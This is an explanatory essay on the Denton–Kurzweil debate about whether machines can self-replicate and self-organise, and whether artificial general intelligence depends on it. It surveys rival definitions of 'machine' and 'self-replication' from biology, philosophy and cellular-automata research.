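# Can machines replicate and organise themselves, and does artificial general intelligence depend on it?

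## The dispute between Michael Denton and Ray Kurzweil

Self-replication is a process in which a system produces another system of its own kind, as when a bacterium divides into two. Self-organisation, in its loosest sense, is order that arises from interactions among a system's parts and not from an outside plan, as when a fertilised egg develops into an animal. Living things do both, and whether machines do, or ever could, may matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system whose intelligence is general, like a person's.

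In 2002 the biologist Michael Denton argued that no machine can replicate or organise itself, and that machine minds are therefore doubtful. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that machines already use the same principles as organisms. Their short exchange settled nothing, but it is a good place to begin because Denton based his claim about minds on claims about reproduction and growth, which are much easier to check.

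### The book and its critics

Kurzweil was known for machines that read print, imitate musical instruments and recognise speech. In his book of forecasts, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in January 1999, he argued that computing power grows exponentially and would keep growing after silicon chips reached their limits, under what he called the law of accelerating returns. He predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would match the human brain in speed and memory around 2020. By 2029, machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and in time they would claim to be conscious.

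The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, described it as an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That description fits Kurzweil's timetable but omits his view that fast hardware would not be enough. He expected the software to come largely from methods that imitate biology, such as neural nets, which are loosely modelled on brain cells, and genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. His forecast therefore assumes that a machine can use the working principles of life, and Denton attacked that assumption.

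Denton's attack on Kurzweil appeared in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a collection of essays by several of Kurzweil's critics, with his replies. Jay Richards edited it for the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, the view that a designing intelligence, not unguided evolution, accounts for living things. *Kiss me, you human*, a press article on the debate, quotes Richards as saying that the real issue was whether mind is "reducible to mechanism or to computation". William Dembski, a philosopher and mathematician, objected that a spiritual machine would have only an impoverished spirituality. Denton, whom Kurzweil (2005) introduces in *The Singularity Is Near* as a biologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, wrote about organisms, and his argument does not depend on a designer or a soul.

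Neither camp has changed its position much since. In Mind Matters (2021), Dembski still recommended the anthology because, he said, the same misconceptions about AI persist. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a New Republic review of a later Kurzweil book, describes him as even more confident of his forecast than before.

The dispute rests on two old doctrines, mechanism and vitalism. Mechanism holds that an organism is an arrangement of physical parts and can be explained, like a machine, by what those parts are and do. Vitalism holds that living things have some power or principle that such an explanation leaves out. Denton spoke of his own "vitalistic model" and complained that almost all professional biologists had accepted mechanism, so he knew he was writing against the consensus. The label "vitalistic" can mislead, because his argument needed a claim about how the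 parts of an organism relate to the whole, and he did not propose a vital fluid or a spirit in the cell.

### Denton's argument

Denton starts from what organisms do. They replicate, and they change form, or "morph", as a caterpillar does when it breaks down much of its body and becomes a butterfly. They regenerate, so a flatworm cut in two can grow into two worms. They also self-assemble, meaning that ready-made components join into a structure through their own properties, without anything putting them in place. The protein shells of many viruses form this way.

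Denton finds none of these powers in the machines that people have built. He writes that no machine can replicate itself "even to the slightest degree". This is an incautious empirical claim about the machines of 2002. Hardly anyone would have objected if he had written that no machine replicates as well as a bacterium. But a single machine that replicates itself even feebly would refute the claim he made, and Kurzweil offered an example.

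Still, what engineers have built shows little about what they might build, and Denton offers a reason why machines and organisms differ. A machine's parts exist before the machine does, whereas an organism's parts form one another, a contrast Kant had already drawn. The cogs of a watch are made before the watch is assembled, and they are still cogs after it is taken apart. In an organism, the heart supplies the kidneys with blood, the kidneys keep that blood fit for the heart, and both grew inside the same embryo along with the vessels that join them. A kidney that is cut out soon deteriorates unless a surgeon transplants it. In a sentence that Kurzweil quotes, Denton writes that "the parts of organic wholes only exist in the whole".

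Denton argues that if the parts exist only in the whole, a designer cannot specify an organism bit by bit and build it from independent modules, but has to specify all of it together. He does not quite conclude that this is impossible, writing that success in engineering new organic forms would take "a completely novel approach". Elsewhere he makes much stronger claims, saying that organisms and machines "belong to different categories of being" and that organic forms are "impenetrable" and "fundamental" realities of existence.

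Denton then extends his argument from life to mind. He calls replication, regeneration and the rest the "lesser" vital powers, some of which bacteria and worms have. He considers conscious reflection a greater power, rarer and far less well understood. If engineers cannot build the lesser powers into a machine, he argues, there is little reason to expect them to build the greater.

This last step is an argument from likelihood, not a proof, because no premise states that a thing must replicate in order to think. A factory-built machine that could not heal itself or reproduce might still reflect on its condition, without contradicting anything Denton wrote about replication and form. Denton infers from machines' failure at one task that they will probably fail at a harder one, much as one would doubt that a cook who has never managed to boil an egg could make a soufflé. The strength of this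 inference depends on whether forming a thought is a harder case of the same kind of task as growing a limb, which Denton's premises do not establish.

Denton also grants that Kurzweil would be right if organisms were machines in all important respects. His objection therefore depends on the comparison between organisms and machines, unlike Searle's, which is that running a program could never by itself amount to understanding. But Kurzweil could still be right even if organisms are not machines, since there might be a way to build a thinking machine without imitating life. Denton needs the argument from likelihood to get from "organisms are not machines" to "thinking machines are unlikely", and he has no other argument for that step.

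### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil shared Denton's "wonderment" at organic systems and agreed that biological design embodies a profound set of principles. He objected to what he called the "unsupported leap" from the fact that organisms use these principles to the conclusion that only biological processes can. He answered that machines can use the same principles and already do. Much of his argument depends on his definition of a machine, given in a parenthesis, as anything that derives from human-directed design.

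Kurzweil answered the claim about replication with the example of the computer virus, software that makes the computers it reaches produce more copies of it. Denton had said that machines cannot replicate themselves to any degree, so one counterexample is enough to refute him, provided that a program counts as a machine and that what a virus does counts as replicating. A sceptic can contest both conditions, the second because the host computer does so much of the work.

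Kurzweil's next example was the genetic algorithm, which he said both reproduces and changes form. An engineer writes a population of candidate designs as strings of code, and a rule, called the fitness function, that scores how well each candidate does the job. The program discards the low scorers and makes a new generation from the high scorers by copying them, mixing their parts and adding small random changes. It then scores the new generation and repeats the process for as many rounds as the engineer chooses. In Kurzweil's experience, this procedure makes many small changes throughout the design at once, rather than perfecting one subsystem at a time, and the solution gradually takes shape. He reported that the results were often asymmetric and ungainly, and pointed out that they fitted Denton's own description of organic molecules, with their "apparent illogic" and lack of obvious modularity.

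In *The Primacy of the First Person*, a rejoinder of July 2002, Dembski objected that evolutionary computation succeeds only when somebody intelligent adapts the algorithm to the problem and chooses the fitness function carefully. He quoted Geoffrey Miller, who held that the solutions are only as good as the fitness functions, and that engineers must put their common sense into the program as well as their goals. Dembski was replying on his own behalf and defending intelligent design, but one can accept his objection without accepting intelligent design. It weakens the claim that the process organises *itself*, since the standard of success comes from outside, but not the claim that the candidates multiply and vary. This would hardly have troubled Kurzweil, who defined a machine as something that people direct.

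Denton had sharply distinguished modular machines from organic wholes, and Kurzweil replied that modularity is a matter of degree. Organisms have recognisable functional units, from molecules up to organs and brain regions, and by Kurzweil's count researchers had modelled how several dozen brain regions transform information by 2005. Some machines are far from modular, and he again cited the products of genetic algorithms as an example. He granted that conventional computers are modular but thought this a strength, since it gives them accurate memories that they can share instantly.

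Kurzweil's reply is persuasive against the criticism he describes, which is that in biology "every element affects every other". But Denton made a different claim, that the parts of an organism *make* each other. The components of an evolved aircraft wing may be so interconnected that none has a separate job, but a factory made them all, and none produced any of the others. Kurzweil's examples therefore show interconnection but not mutual production. The replies to Denton weaken this claim less than any of his other premises.

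Denton and Kurzweil agreed about emergence more than either seems to have noticed. An emergent property is one that a whole has but its parts alone do not. Denton called organic forms "genuinely emergent realities". Kurzweil agreed, and saw no need for vitalism to explain them. He argued that emergent properties come from patterns, and that "nothing restricts patterns and their emergent properties to natural systems". He made the same argument in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion between the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design and contributors to the volume. He told a questioner that nothing in biological systems resists emulation by nonbiological ones, and that there is no clear boundary between the two. He cited people with cochlear implants or with the neural implant for Parkinson's disease, whom nobody regards as less than fully human.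 The implants are good evidence that an artificial part can take over some of a living part's function, but not that it can grow or repair itself, and surgeons replace them when they fail.

Dembski, an ally of Denton's, accepted that complex material systems can have emergent properties that no modular account will explain, and he cited Denton's treatment of protein folding as an example. But he denied that mind is one of these properties. He also protested that nothing in his own essay required machines to be modular, yet three years later Kurzweil wrote that Dembski and Denton "share the same limited view of machines". Dembski objects that machines are only matter, while Denton objects to how that matter is arranged. Denton conceded that someone who came to think machines could be arranged like organisms would have no further quarrel with Kurzweil.

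Kurzweil's most general reply was that engineers' failure to do something so far is weak evidence that they never will. He pointed out that Denton himself, in conversation, had expected the problem of predicting how proteins fold to be solved in perhaps a decade. Kurzweil also compared the most complex genetic algorithms of the time, which used codes of tens of thousands of bits, with the human genome, which has billions of bits, or only tens of millions of bytes after compression. Extrapolating the rate of growth, he expected such methods to match the complexity of human intelligence within about two decades, by about 2025. This forecast deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it relies on comparing lengths of code, and a long code does not guarantee a good design.

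Kurzweil's reply of "not yet" is a fair answer to Denton's claim that organisms and machines belong to different categories of being, because a list of things no one has built cannot support a claim about what is possible. The reply is weaker against Denton's argument about what is likely. Denton could agree that failure so far proves nothing about the future and still say that it should lower expectations. Kurzweil had to show progress on the powers in question to raise those expectations again, so his examples matter more to his case than the words "not yet" do.

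Kurzweil also replied, almost in passing, that re-creating the brain's processes does not require folding proteins, and that some neural implants already worked inside people's heads without folding any. He did not extend this argument to replication and regeneration. Had he done so, it would have challenged Denton's last step directly, since an engineer could perhaps build a thinking machine without those powers. Kurzweil spent most of his effort on showing that machines have the powers of life, and little on asking whether a thinking machine would need them.

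Kurzweil repeats most of his 2002 reply in *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "The Criticism from Holism" at the end of a chapter of responses to critics. This version leaves out the computer virus and Denton's remark that no machine replicates in the slightest degree. It mentions self-replication only in a list of vital characteristics that, according to Kurzweil, Denton is "far too quick" to deny to other physical systems, and it gives no example of a replicating machine. He still uses the computer virus as an example in the preceding chapter, on the dangers of new technology, where he calls it a "fully nonbiological self-replicating entity".

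### Four words

Much of the disagreement comes down to the meaning of four words: machine, replicate, organise and intelligence.

Denton uses *machine* to mean an assembly of independently made parts that keep their form and properties outside the whole. If the word means that, no machine could have parts that form one another, and his central contrast is true by definition, whatever engineers build. Kurzweil applies the word to anything that derives from human-directed design. A bacterium that chemists had designed and built from scratch would then be a machine that replicates. Denton allowed that engineers might find a way to make new organic forms, so the two could conceivably agree on every fact about such a bacterium and disagree only about whether to call it a machine.

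A virus replicates if *replicate* means only bringing about a copy, but the case for saying so is much weaker if the word means doing most of the work oneself. *Organise* also has looser and stricter senses. A genetic algorithm organises itself in the loose sense because it produces order that nobody planned in detail. Stricter definitions also require a system to change its own rules, which a genetic algorithm does not do if its fitness function stays as the engineer set it.

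*Intelligence* may be the most troublesome of the four. In 1999 Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources in reaching goals, which is a kind of performance that can be tested. Denton wrote instead of conscious reflection. Kurzweil held that no objective test can settle whether a machine is conscious, and he predicted only that people would come to accept that some machines are. A machine could therefore meet Kurzweil's definition without resolving Denton's doubt.

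## What counts as a machine

Denton and Kurzweil used different definitions of *machine*, and neither defended his at length. Other people who compare organisms with machines use at least two more, and whether a bacterium counts as a machine depends on which of the four is used. Some of Denton's claims can be judged true or false from the definition alone, without examining any device.

### Four definitions

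Kurzweil defines a machine as anything that derives from human-directed design, so whether something is a machine depends only on its origin. By this definition, a single living cell that chemists designed and built would be enough to refute Denton. If a wild bacterium matched that cell molecule for molecule, only the artificial cell would be a machine, although no test on the two cells could tell them apart. The artificial cell would prove that people can make living things, but not that anything like a computer can do what living things do.

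Denton's definition concerns structure, since it requires a machine's parts to be made independently. It has the opposite defect, because it makes his main contrast true whatever engineers build. If an engineer built a device that grew its own organs, Denton could answer that it was no longer a machine. Under this definition, no evidence could overturn his claims about growth and about parts that make each other, which are the larger part of his case. Evidence could still overturn his claim about replication. A robot that assembled a second robot like itself from ready-made parts would be a machine in the narrow sense, and it would have replicated, at least to a slight degree.

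A more technical definition comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adopts it and explains it using the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of calculation. In this model, a head reads a symbol on a tape. A table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the head's current state, what the head writes and whether it moves left, moves right or halts. A machine in the formal sense is any physical or mathematical system that corresponds to such a device, so that an algorithm fully describes how it works. Jaeger adds that an outside agent must have given the system its purpose. A lawn mower, for example, mows because somebody wants short grass, and anyone who knows this can say what each part is for.

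Jaeger argues that a cell fails both conditions. If its genome is compared to the tape, and the enzymes that read the genome to the head, then the cell makes its head by reading its tape, which a Turing machine does not do. The enzymes also have to fold into a working shape, which requires a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains and the genome does not encode. Rosen went further and offered a mathematical proof, which others dispute, that no algorithm can simulate an organism completely.

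Some physicists hold that every natural process is a computation, which would make both organisms and the weather machines. Jaeger answers that they confuse simulating a process with being one, and that Turing was modelling a person who calculates by rote, not the physical world. Denton and Kurzweil's dispute doesn't require settling this question, because the condition about purpose is enough to decide whether an artificial cell is a machine. If the cell's goals arise from its own organisation, it is not a machine, whoever built it. The formal definition therefore supports Denton's use of the word "machine" but doesn't limit what Kurzweil could build. Jaeger expects that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

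The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word "machine" differently, to mean a system that can be defined by the relations among its components, whatever those components are made of. In the early 1970s they coined *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for the way a living system continuously makes its own components and boundary, and they called an organism an autopoietic machine. A car factory is also a machine, but it produces something other than itself. They left purpose out of their definition because they thought that observers read purposes into systems. Under this definition, Denton's remark about replication is false, because every bacterium is a machine that replicates. This gives Kurzweil's argument little support, since the existence of such machines in nature does not show that people can build one.

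The usage has misled careful readers, including the computer scientist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin. Their paper *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021) lists Varela and Maturana among those who argue against regarding cells as machines. Bongard and Levin have a point, though, because Maturana and Varela rejected much of what other people mean by calling a cell a machine, above all the idea that it exists to make a product.

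### Nicholson against Bongard and Levin

In *Organisms*, the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2013) makes the fullest case that organisms are not machines. He grants that both are bounded physical systems that obey natural laws, turn energy into work and operate towards ends. But he argues that a machine is extrinsically purposive, meaning that it serves its maker or user, while an organism is intrinsically purposive, meaning that it acts to keep itself in existence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner is good for the air conditioner, which is good for its owner. An elephant's heart is good for the elephant, but the elephant is not *for* anything.

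Nicholson derives the other differences from this one, including Denton's point that the parts of an organism produce and maintain each other. He also argues that the whole organism shapes its parts, and cites experiments on newts from the 1940s. Newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes have larger but fewer cells. In cross-section, the wall of one kidney duct contained five to eight cells in embryos with one set of chromosomes, three to five in normal embryos with two sets, and one to three in embryos with five sets, but the duct was the same size in all of them. A brick wall built to the usual plan with much bigger bricks would be bigger. The experiments are good evidence that embryos regulate their size, but an engineer could design a control system that holds a dimension constant while the components vary. It would be harder to design a machine whose parts produce each other.

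The early cyberneticists, who studied control by feedback, objected that a thermostat and a target-seeking torpedo correct their own errors and seem to pursue goals. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener concluded that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living dog, we would have to credit both with the same kind of purpose to be consistent. Nicholson replies that things with very different insides can behave the same way. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest grain, and it influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. An examination after his death showed that he had loaded the tail with fake droppings before each performance.

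Nicholson proposes a better test than behaviour, which is to ask what happens when the system stops. A switched-off thermostat is still a thermostat, whereas an organism that stops working falls apart. The test works well for an elephant, but less well for a frozen human embryo, which can stay inactive for years and then resume its development. Nicholson could answer that the cold is preserving the embryo, which must keep itself going again once it thaws. That seems right, but it means that organisms can be paused, so what distinguishes them from machines is what they have to do while they are running.

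Nicholson does not share Denton's pessimism. He wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet created an organism artificially. He did not count the J. Craig Venter Institute's 2010 cell, because the researchers had put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into an existing cell. But he thought artificial origin unimportant, since a living system that engineers built from scratch would act on its own behalf like any other. He would class such a system as an organism made by people, whereas Kurzweil would call it a living machine.

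Bongard and Levin answer that the critics are comparing life with the machines of the last century. Nicholson's own history gives them some support. He recounts how biologists compared the organism to a clock, then a steam engine, a chemical factory and a computer, as each became the leading machine of its time. In 2019 he had listed four features of machines: specificity, constraint, efficiency and non-continuity, which means that one can stop a machine, take it apart, repair it and reassemble it. Bongard and Levin reply that engineers now specify the procedure that trains a neural network, but not the resulting network. Evolutionary algorithms, which include Kurzweil's genetic algorithms, produce designs with duplicated and redundant parts, much as natural evolution does. Inspecting a single connection in a large network explains very little of what the network does. They also point to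 hybrids, such as brains with electronic implants, and to their own work on xenobots, small moving bodies that surgeons assembled from frog cells to a computer's design.

Under their new definition, a machine is a system that extends and automates an agent's power to change the world. Its parts must be several steps removed from raw materials, and it must be the product of deliberate design, evolution or both. It must also work by principles that people can discover and use to control it, even if only by persuasion. The definition includes software, synthetic organisms, and domesticated plants and animals.

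These replies work well against Nicholson's 2019 list but less well against his 2013 argument. A trained network may be hard to analyse, but its owner can store it on a disk for a year and restart it unchanged, and it makes none of the chips it runs on. Bongard and Levin come closer to answering the 2013 argument when they observe that interlinked industries manufacture the parts of modern machines. Taken together, the machines of an industrial economy do make machines, though people still do much of the work. Bongard and Levin also concede that, for now, living things differ in having a similar organisation at every scale, with cells and tissues that pursue their own goals, but they see no deep reason why engineers could not copy this. Kurzweil likewise answered "not yet", but Bongard and Levin give better examples.

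Bongard and Levin are closer to Nicholson than their papers' titles suggest. They define a machine by its usefulness to some agent, which is very nearly what Nicholson calls extrinsic purpose. The two sides would agree about what a sheepdog does but classify it differently. By Bongard and Levin's definition, it is a machine. Nicholson says that breeders "hijack" an organism's activity for their own ends, so for him the dog is still an organism, even though it also serves people's purposes.

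Later work has mostly moved away from seeking a better definition. In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) recommend replacing hard boundaries between categories with a pragmatic view that depends on the observer. A table in the paper gives organisms designed by AI as a counterexample to the division between machines and life forms. Jaeger (2023) relies on Nicholson for the claim that an organism's goals originate within it. *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems, The Dependency of The Mechanical on The Organic* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2024) responds to the 2021 paper with the thesis that mechanical systems depend on organic ones.

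Levin's wording has varied. In *Machine Life* he calls living things "remarkable, agential, morally-important machines", but in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay online by April 2025, he argues that it is a mistake to say either that living things are machines or that they are not. In his view, to call something a machine is to propose a set of tools for dealing with it. Treating a body as a mechanical device works for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist, and experiments have to show which tools suit a cell. He complains, fairly, that people who deny that living things are machines rarely say whether they mean old machines, present ones or anything engineers might ever build. His view is sensible advice for a laboratory, but it helps less with Denton's question, because whether the parts of a system make one another does not depend on which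 tools an observer finds useful.

### The descendants of an artefact

A thought experiment makes the differences between the definitions clearer. In *What is a machine?* (2024), Schulz and Hastings imagine a civilisation of inorganic beings that lived somewhere in the galaxy long before us. Its engineers take up carbon chemistry as a new technology, learning to store information in chains of nucleotides, make proteins and enclose reactions in fatty membranes. Eventually they build simple bacteria-like cells that replicate. Some of these cells freeze into drifting matter, reach the young Earth and evolve into everything now alive, including people. Schulz and Hastings think the story is highly improbable but possible.

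Schulz and Hastings ask whether humans would be machines if engineers had made the first cells. Those cells would be artefacts, since they were made to a plan. The cells they produced would seem to be artefacts too, like the products of a fully automated assembly line. Mutation and selection would then gradually change their descendants, with no generation clearly the first that isn't a machine. Schulz and Hastings therefore define a machine as a material thing with specialised parts that serves a specific purpose, consumes energy when it runs, and is an artefact *or has evolved from one*. They conclude that humans would be machines. The condition about purpose is difficult to reconcile with this conclusion, because even if the engineers made the cells for a purpose, it is hard to see what purpose of theirs humans now serve.

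The other definitions divide as follows.

| Definition | The first engineered cells | Their intelligent descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, with "human" widened to "intelligent" | Machines | Machines, if unguided evolution still counts as deriving from design |
| Denton | Not machines, once they make their own parts | Not machines |
| Rosen and Jaeger | Not machines | Not machines |
| Maturana and Varela | Machines | Machines, with or without the engineers |
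| Nicholson | Not machines | Not machines |
| Bongard and Levin | Machines | Machines only where they extend some agent's power |
| Schulz and Hastings | Machines | Machines |

Kurzweil's entry is the least certain. He counted the products of genetic algorithms as machines although nobody plans them in detail, but an engineer chooses what those algorithms select for, which nobody did for natural selection on Earth. Denton's definition has the odd consequence that, if the engineers assembled the first cell from molecules they had made separately, it began as a machine and stopped being one as it replaced its parts.

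Any definition by origin also makes our status as machines depend on events that no examination of a human body could reveal. Our kidneys and brains would work the same way whether the story were true or false. Schulz and Hastings note that creationism would make humans machines as well, since it too traces them back to an intelligent maker. Intelligent design would seem to have the same result, which is a problem for the publishers of Denton's essay because they support it.

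Schulz and Hastings devised the story to answer Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues that AGI is impossible because nobody can engineer a complex system. As Schulz and Hastings read them, Landgrebe and Smith count something as engineered only if its makers intended its outputs and can predict its behaviour from a mathematical model. An intelligence that evolved from self-replicating artefacts would fail that test but still be intelligent. Denton could defend his position by similarly refusing to call anything a machine once it had developed beyond what its engineers planned. But he would then have no objection left to Kurzweil's forecast that people will one day build something that thinks.

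## What counts as self-replication

Whether Denton was right that no machine replicates "even to the slightest degree" depends on what *replicate* means. If it means leading to more things like itself, then a salt crystal replicates when it adds layers in the same pattern in strong brine, a fire replicates when its sparks start other fires, and a chain letter replicates when its readers copy it and pass it on. The chain letter is also a machine by Kurzweil's definition, since somebody designed it, so under this broad meaning of *replicate* it would be a counterexample to Denton's claim.

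No organism would count as self-replicating if the definition required it to copy itself without outside help. A biological virus can copy itself only inside a living cell. A rabbit needs food and a mate, so strictly speaking no single rabbit replicates. A bacterium needs no partner, but the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian (2022) points out in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* that it needs plenty of water and nutrients that are themselves complex molecules, such as amino acids and sugars. Anyone who says a robot does not self-replicate because it uses ready-made motors therefore has to explain why a bacterium can use ready-made sugars and still count.

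A definition also cannot require exact copies. In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009), the mathematician Bryant Adams and the engineer Hod Lipson treat replication as a limit that reproduction approaches as the differences between parent and offspring shrink. Nothing reaches this limit, because even two otherwise identical things differ in location. A usable definition therefore needs to allow some difference. It also needs to specify which pattern should recur. Growth can count as replication of a crystal's pattern, because the crystal contains more of that pattern as it grows, but not as replication of a baby, because a growing baby does not contain more and more babies.

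### Trivial and non-trivial replication

Much of the work on what counts as self-replication concerns cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell has one of a few states and changes it at each step depending on the states of its neighbours. John von Neumann designed a self-replicating machine in such a grid, but *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that he never defined what made it non-trivial. A rule that makes every cell next to an active cell active too shows why a definition is needed. One active cell soon becomes thousands, but this kind of replication is called trivial because the object's surroundings, here the grid's rule, do all the copying.

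Arthur Burks, who completed von Neumann's book on the subject, wanted a replicator to have some minimum complexity and also required it to be a Turing machine. Christopher Langton, who designed much simpler replicating patterns, objected that this excludes every natural organism along with the trivial cases, because nobody had shown that any organism is equivalent to a Turing machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* proves that some cellular automata can host a universal computer but cannot support anything that replicates, so Burks's requirement describes a different ability from the one he was trying to define.

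Requiring a minimum level of complexity would not work either. Under a rule usually attributed to Edward Fredkin, a cell becomes active if an odd number of its four neighbours are active, and inactive otherwise. Any pattern on this grid later reappears as four separate copies, then at certain later times as sixteen, sixty-four and so on. Doubrovinski (2026) proves this in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* and notes that the pattern can be arbitrarily intricate, so no complexity threshold would exclude this kind of copying.

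Under Doubrovinski's own definition, a self-replicating object must produce any number of separate copies, given enough time. It must also divide into a code and a machine that respond differently to damage. Most random changes to the code show up in the offspring, but most changes to the machine do not, because the offspring's machine is built afresh from the code. Similarly, a puppy can inherit a mutation but not a docked tail. It must also be possible to work out the machine from the code, and the code must stop multiplying if someone removes the machine. Patterns under Fredkin's rule fail this last condition because the grid copies whatever is left of them. The spreading active cell fails the first condition because it produces one growing patch and never a separate copy.

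Observation alone would not show whether each new machine comes from the description or straight from the old machine. Doubrovinski shows that, in an abstract model, an undisturbed run can look the same either way. The definition is precise, but it applies only to grids, and what it excludes is better established than what it includes. Doubrovinski shows that von Neumann's design satisfies it only if certain stated hypotheses hold.

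The definition may also admit objects that do almost none of the copying themselves. Suppose the grid copied any string of code that touched a single "catalyst" cell, and put a new catalyst beside each finished copy. The string and its catalyst could then pass every test. Doubrovinski therefore also measures how much of the work an object does, by the complexity of the simplest machine that could take over its job. In this example, that machine is one cell.

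### Replicators and reproducers

Biologists and philosophers of biology make a different distinction, between copying information and producing offspring. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He wanted a broader term than "gene", and held that replicators survive for a long time in the form of copies, multiply, and do so accurately. His definition doesn't specify what does the copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares genes to a page on a photocopier, where we care about what is on the page and ignore the photocopier, even if it does all the work. Some critics took Dawkins to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide could copy itself, which no biologist has believed.

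By this definition, the note that says "copy me" is a replicator, but a rabbit is not. Dawkins denied that organisms are replicators, partly because sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes and partly because organisms do not pass on changes to their bodies. He took the same view of asexual organisms, so a bacterium's whole genome could count as one replicator but the bacterium could not. Similarly, if a robot built a second robot from a stored plan, the plan would be a replicator and the robot would not. The definition is therefore little use for judging Denton's claim, which was about whole organisms and whole machines.

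The philosopher James Griesemer defines a reproducer as something that makes its offspring partly out of its own parts, which give the offspring the capacity to develop until it can reproduce too. When a bacterium divides, each daughter keeps part of the parent's membrane and some of its ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. A photocopy does not qualify as offspring in this sense because it contains none of the original's paper or ink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer objects that a theory of replicators broad enough to cover culture cannot refer to any particular mechanism, and so may fail to explain what causes what in living cells. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, instead proposes units in which heredity and development are "entwined".

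Under this definition, a robot that built a perfect copy of itself from bought parts would not reproduce, however little help it had. If the robot gave the copy one of its own screws, it would meet the requirement to share matter, but nobody would think the screw made the difference. Transferred parts matter because of what they do in development, and a screw does very little.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, challenged the requirement of material overlap with examples including retroviruses. HIV carries its genes as RNA. An infected cell makes DNA from that RNA and then new RNA from the DNA, so the new virus particles need not contain any of the old one's matter. Godfrey-Smith concluded that reproduction can be formal, with only structure passed on, as well as material. Griesemer used HIV as a test case and argued that it still counts as a reproducer, one whose development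 depends on help from its surroundings.

Godfrey-Smith's scheme in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) sorts reproducers by where their reproductive machinery is. A *simple* reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own machinery with outside energy and raw materials, and has no parts that can themselves reproduce. A *collective* reproducer, such as a rabbit, has parts that can themselves reproduce, in this case cells. A *scaffolded* reproducer, such as a virus or a chromosome, relies on something else to copy it, or multiplies when the larger thing that contains it does. A virus therefore counts as a reproducer even though it needs a cell to copy it.

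### Butler's clover

Perhaps a machine can count as self-replicating even if it relies on people, as a virus relies on a cell. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author who fears that machines will supplant humanity argues that a machine has a reproductive system if it systematically produces other machines. To the objection that people make the machines do this, he replies that nobody denies red clover a reproductive system because it needs bumble-bees to carry its pollen. The bees are part of the clover's reproductive system, and people may likewise be part of the machines'.

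He also answers the objection that machines do not make their own kind, since no thimble was ever made by a thimble. A butterfly does not directly make a butterfly either, he replies, but lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. Adams and Lipson give a neater example with three imaginary robot types. A robot of type A builds two of type B and converts one of them into type C, which then converts the other B into an A. No robot built another of its own type, but there are now two As instead of one. Indirect reproduction therefore seems to count as self-replication, and the harder question is whether the helpers can be people.

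A helper can understand reproduction and control its timing without taking it over, so it matters less than it first appears that an engineer understands what he is making and a bee does not. Gregor Mendel knew what he was doing when he pollinated peas by hand, and he chose each cross, but the peas still reproduced. Dog breeders decide which dogs will mate and when, but the dogs still have the puppies.

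An engineer also has much more control over the offspring than Mendel did. A bee cannot make a clover seed grow into a thistle, because the seed determines most of what the plant will be. Mendel could choose the parents, but he had to work with the genes they had. An engineer who has built one steam engine can build the next to a completely different design. Filing a notch in the first engine does not change the next one, but altering the drawings changes every later engine. In Doubrovinski's terms, the drawings are the code, and they are kept outside the engine. If anything here reproduces, it is the whole system of drawings, factory and staff.

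Butler's argument is a good answer to the claim that needing help rules out reproduction, but it does not show that a steam engine reproduces the way clover does. A machine that carried its own plans, and needed people only to follow them, would come much closer. By this standard, even the "copy me" note is more like clover than a steam engine is, because its readers copy the words already on it.

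Engineers disagree about how much outside control self-replication allows. Adams and Lipson report that Chirikjian's group calls a system "replicating", but not "self-replicating", if an outside agent controls the process even partially. Clover probably counts as self-replicating, since the bee that pollinates it helps without controlling much. If Mendel's choice of pollen counts as control, the peas he crossed only replicated, while a pea in the next row that fertilised itself self-replicated. It seems better to count only control over what the offspring will be. Adams and Lipson leave control out of their measure, which gives the same result whether a person hands a robot its parts one at a time or the robot draws them from an endless supply.

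### Measures of degree

Adams and Lipson think self-replication is a matter of degree, and on that view Denton's "slightest degree" has a fairly definite meaning. They compare a future in which the object is present at the start with one in which it is missing but the surroundings are as similar as possible. For each future, they add up how much of the object's pattern is present over time. They then divide the total with the object by the total without it and take the logarithm. The score is positive if the object led to more things like itself, negative if it led to fewer, and zero if it made no difference to their number.

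Suppose someone puts one bacterium into a dish of broth and counts the bacteria four times, finding 1, 2, 4 and 8, a total of 15. In an identical dish without it, a stray bacterium of the same kind drifts in before the third count, so the counts are 0, 0, 1 and 2, a total of 3. The first bacterium's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these totals, which is 5, so it scores about 1.6. If the stray had arrived one count earlier, the second total would have been 7 and the score about 0.76. The first bacterium divides equally fast in both cases, but adding it makes less difference when another would have arrived sooner anyway. The full measure adds up the counts over all future time.

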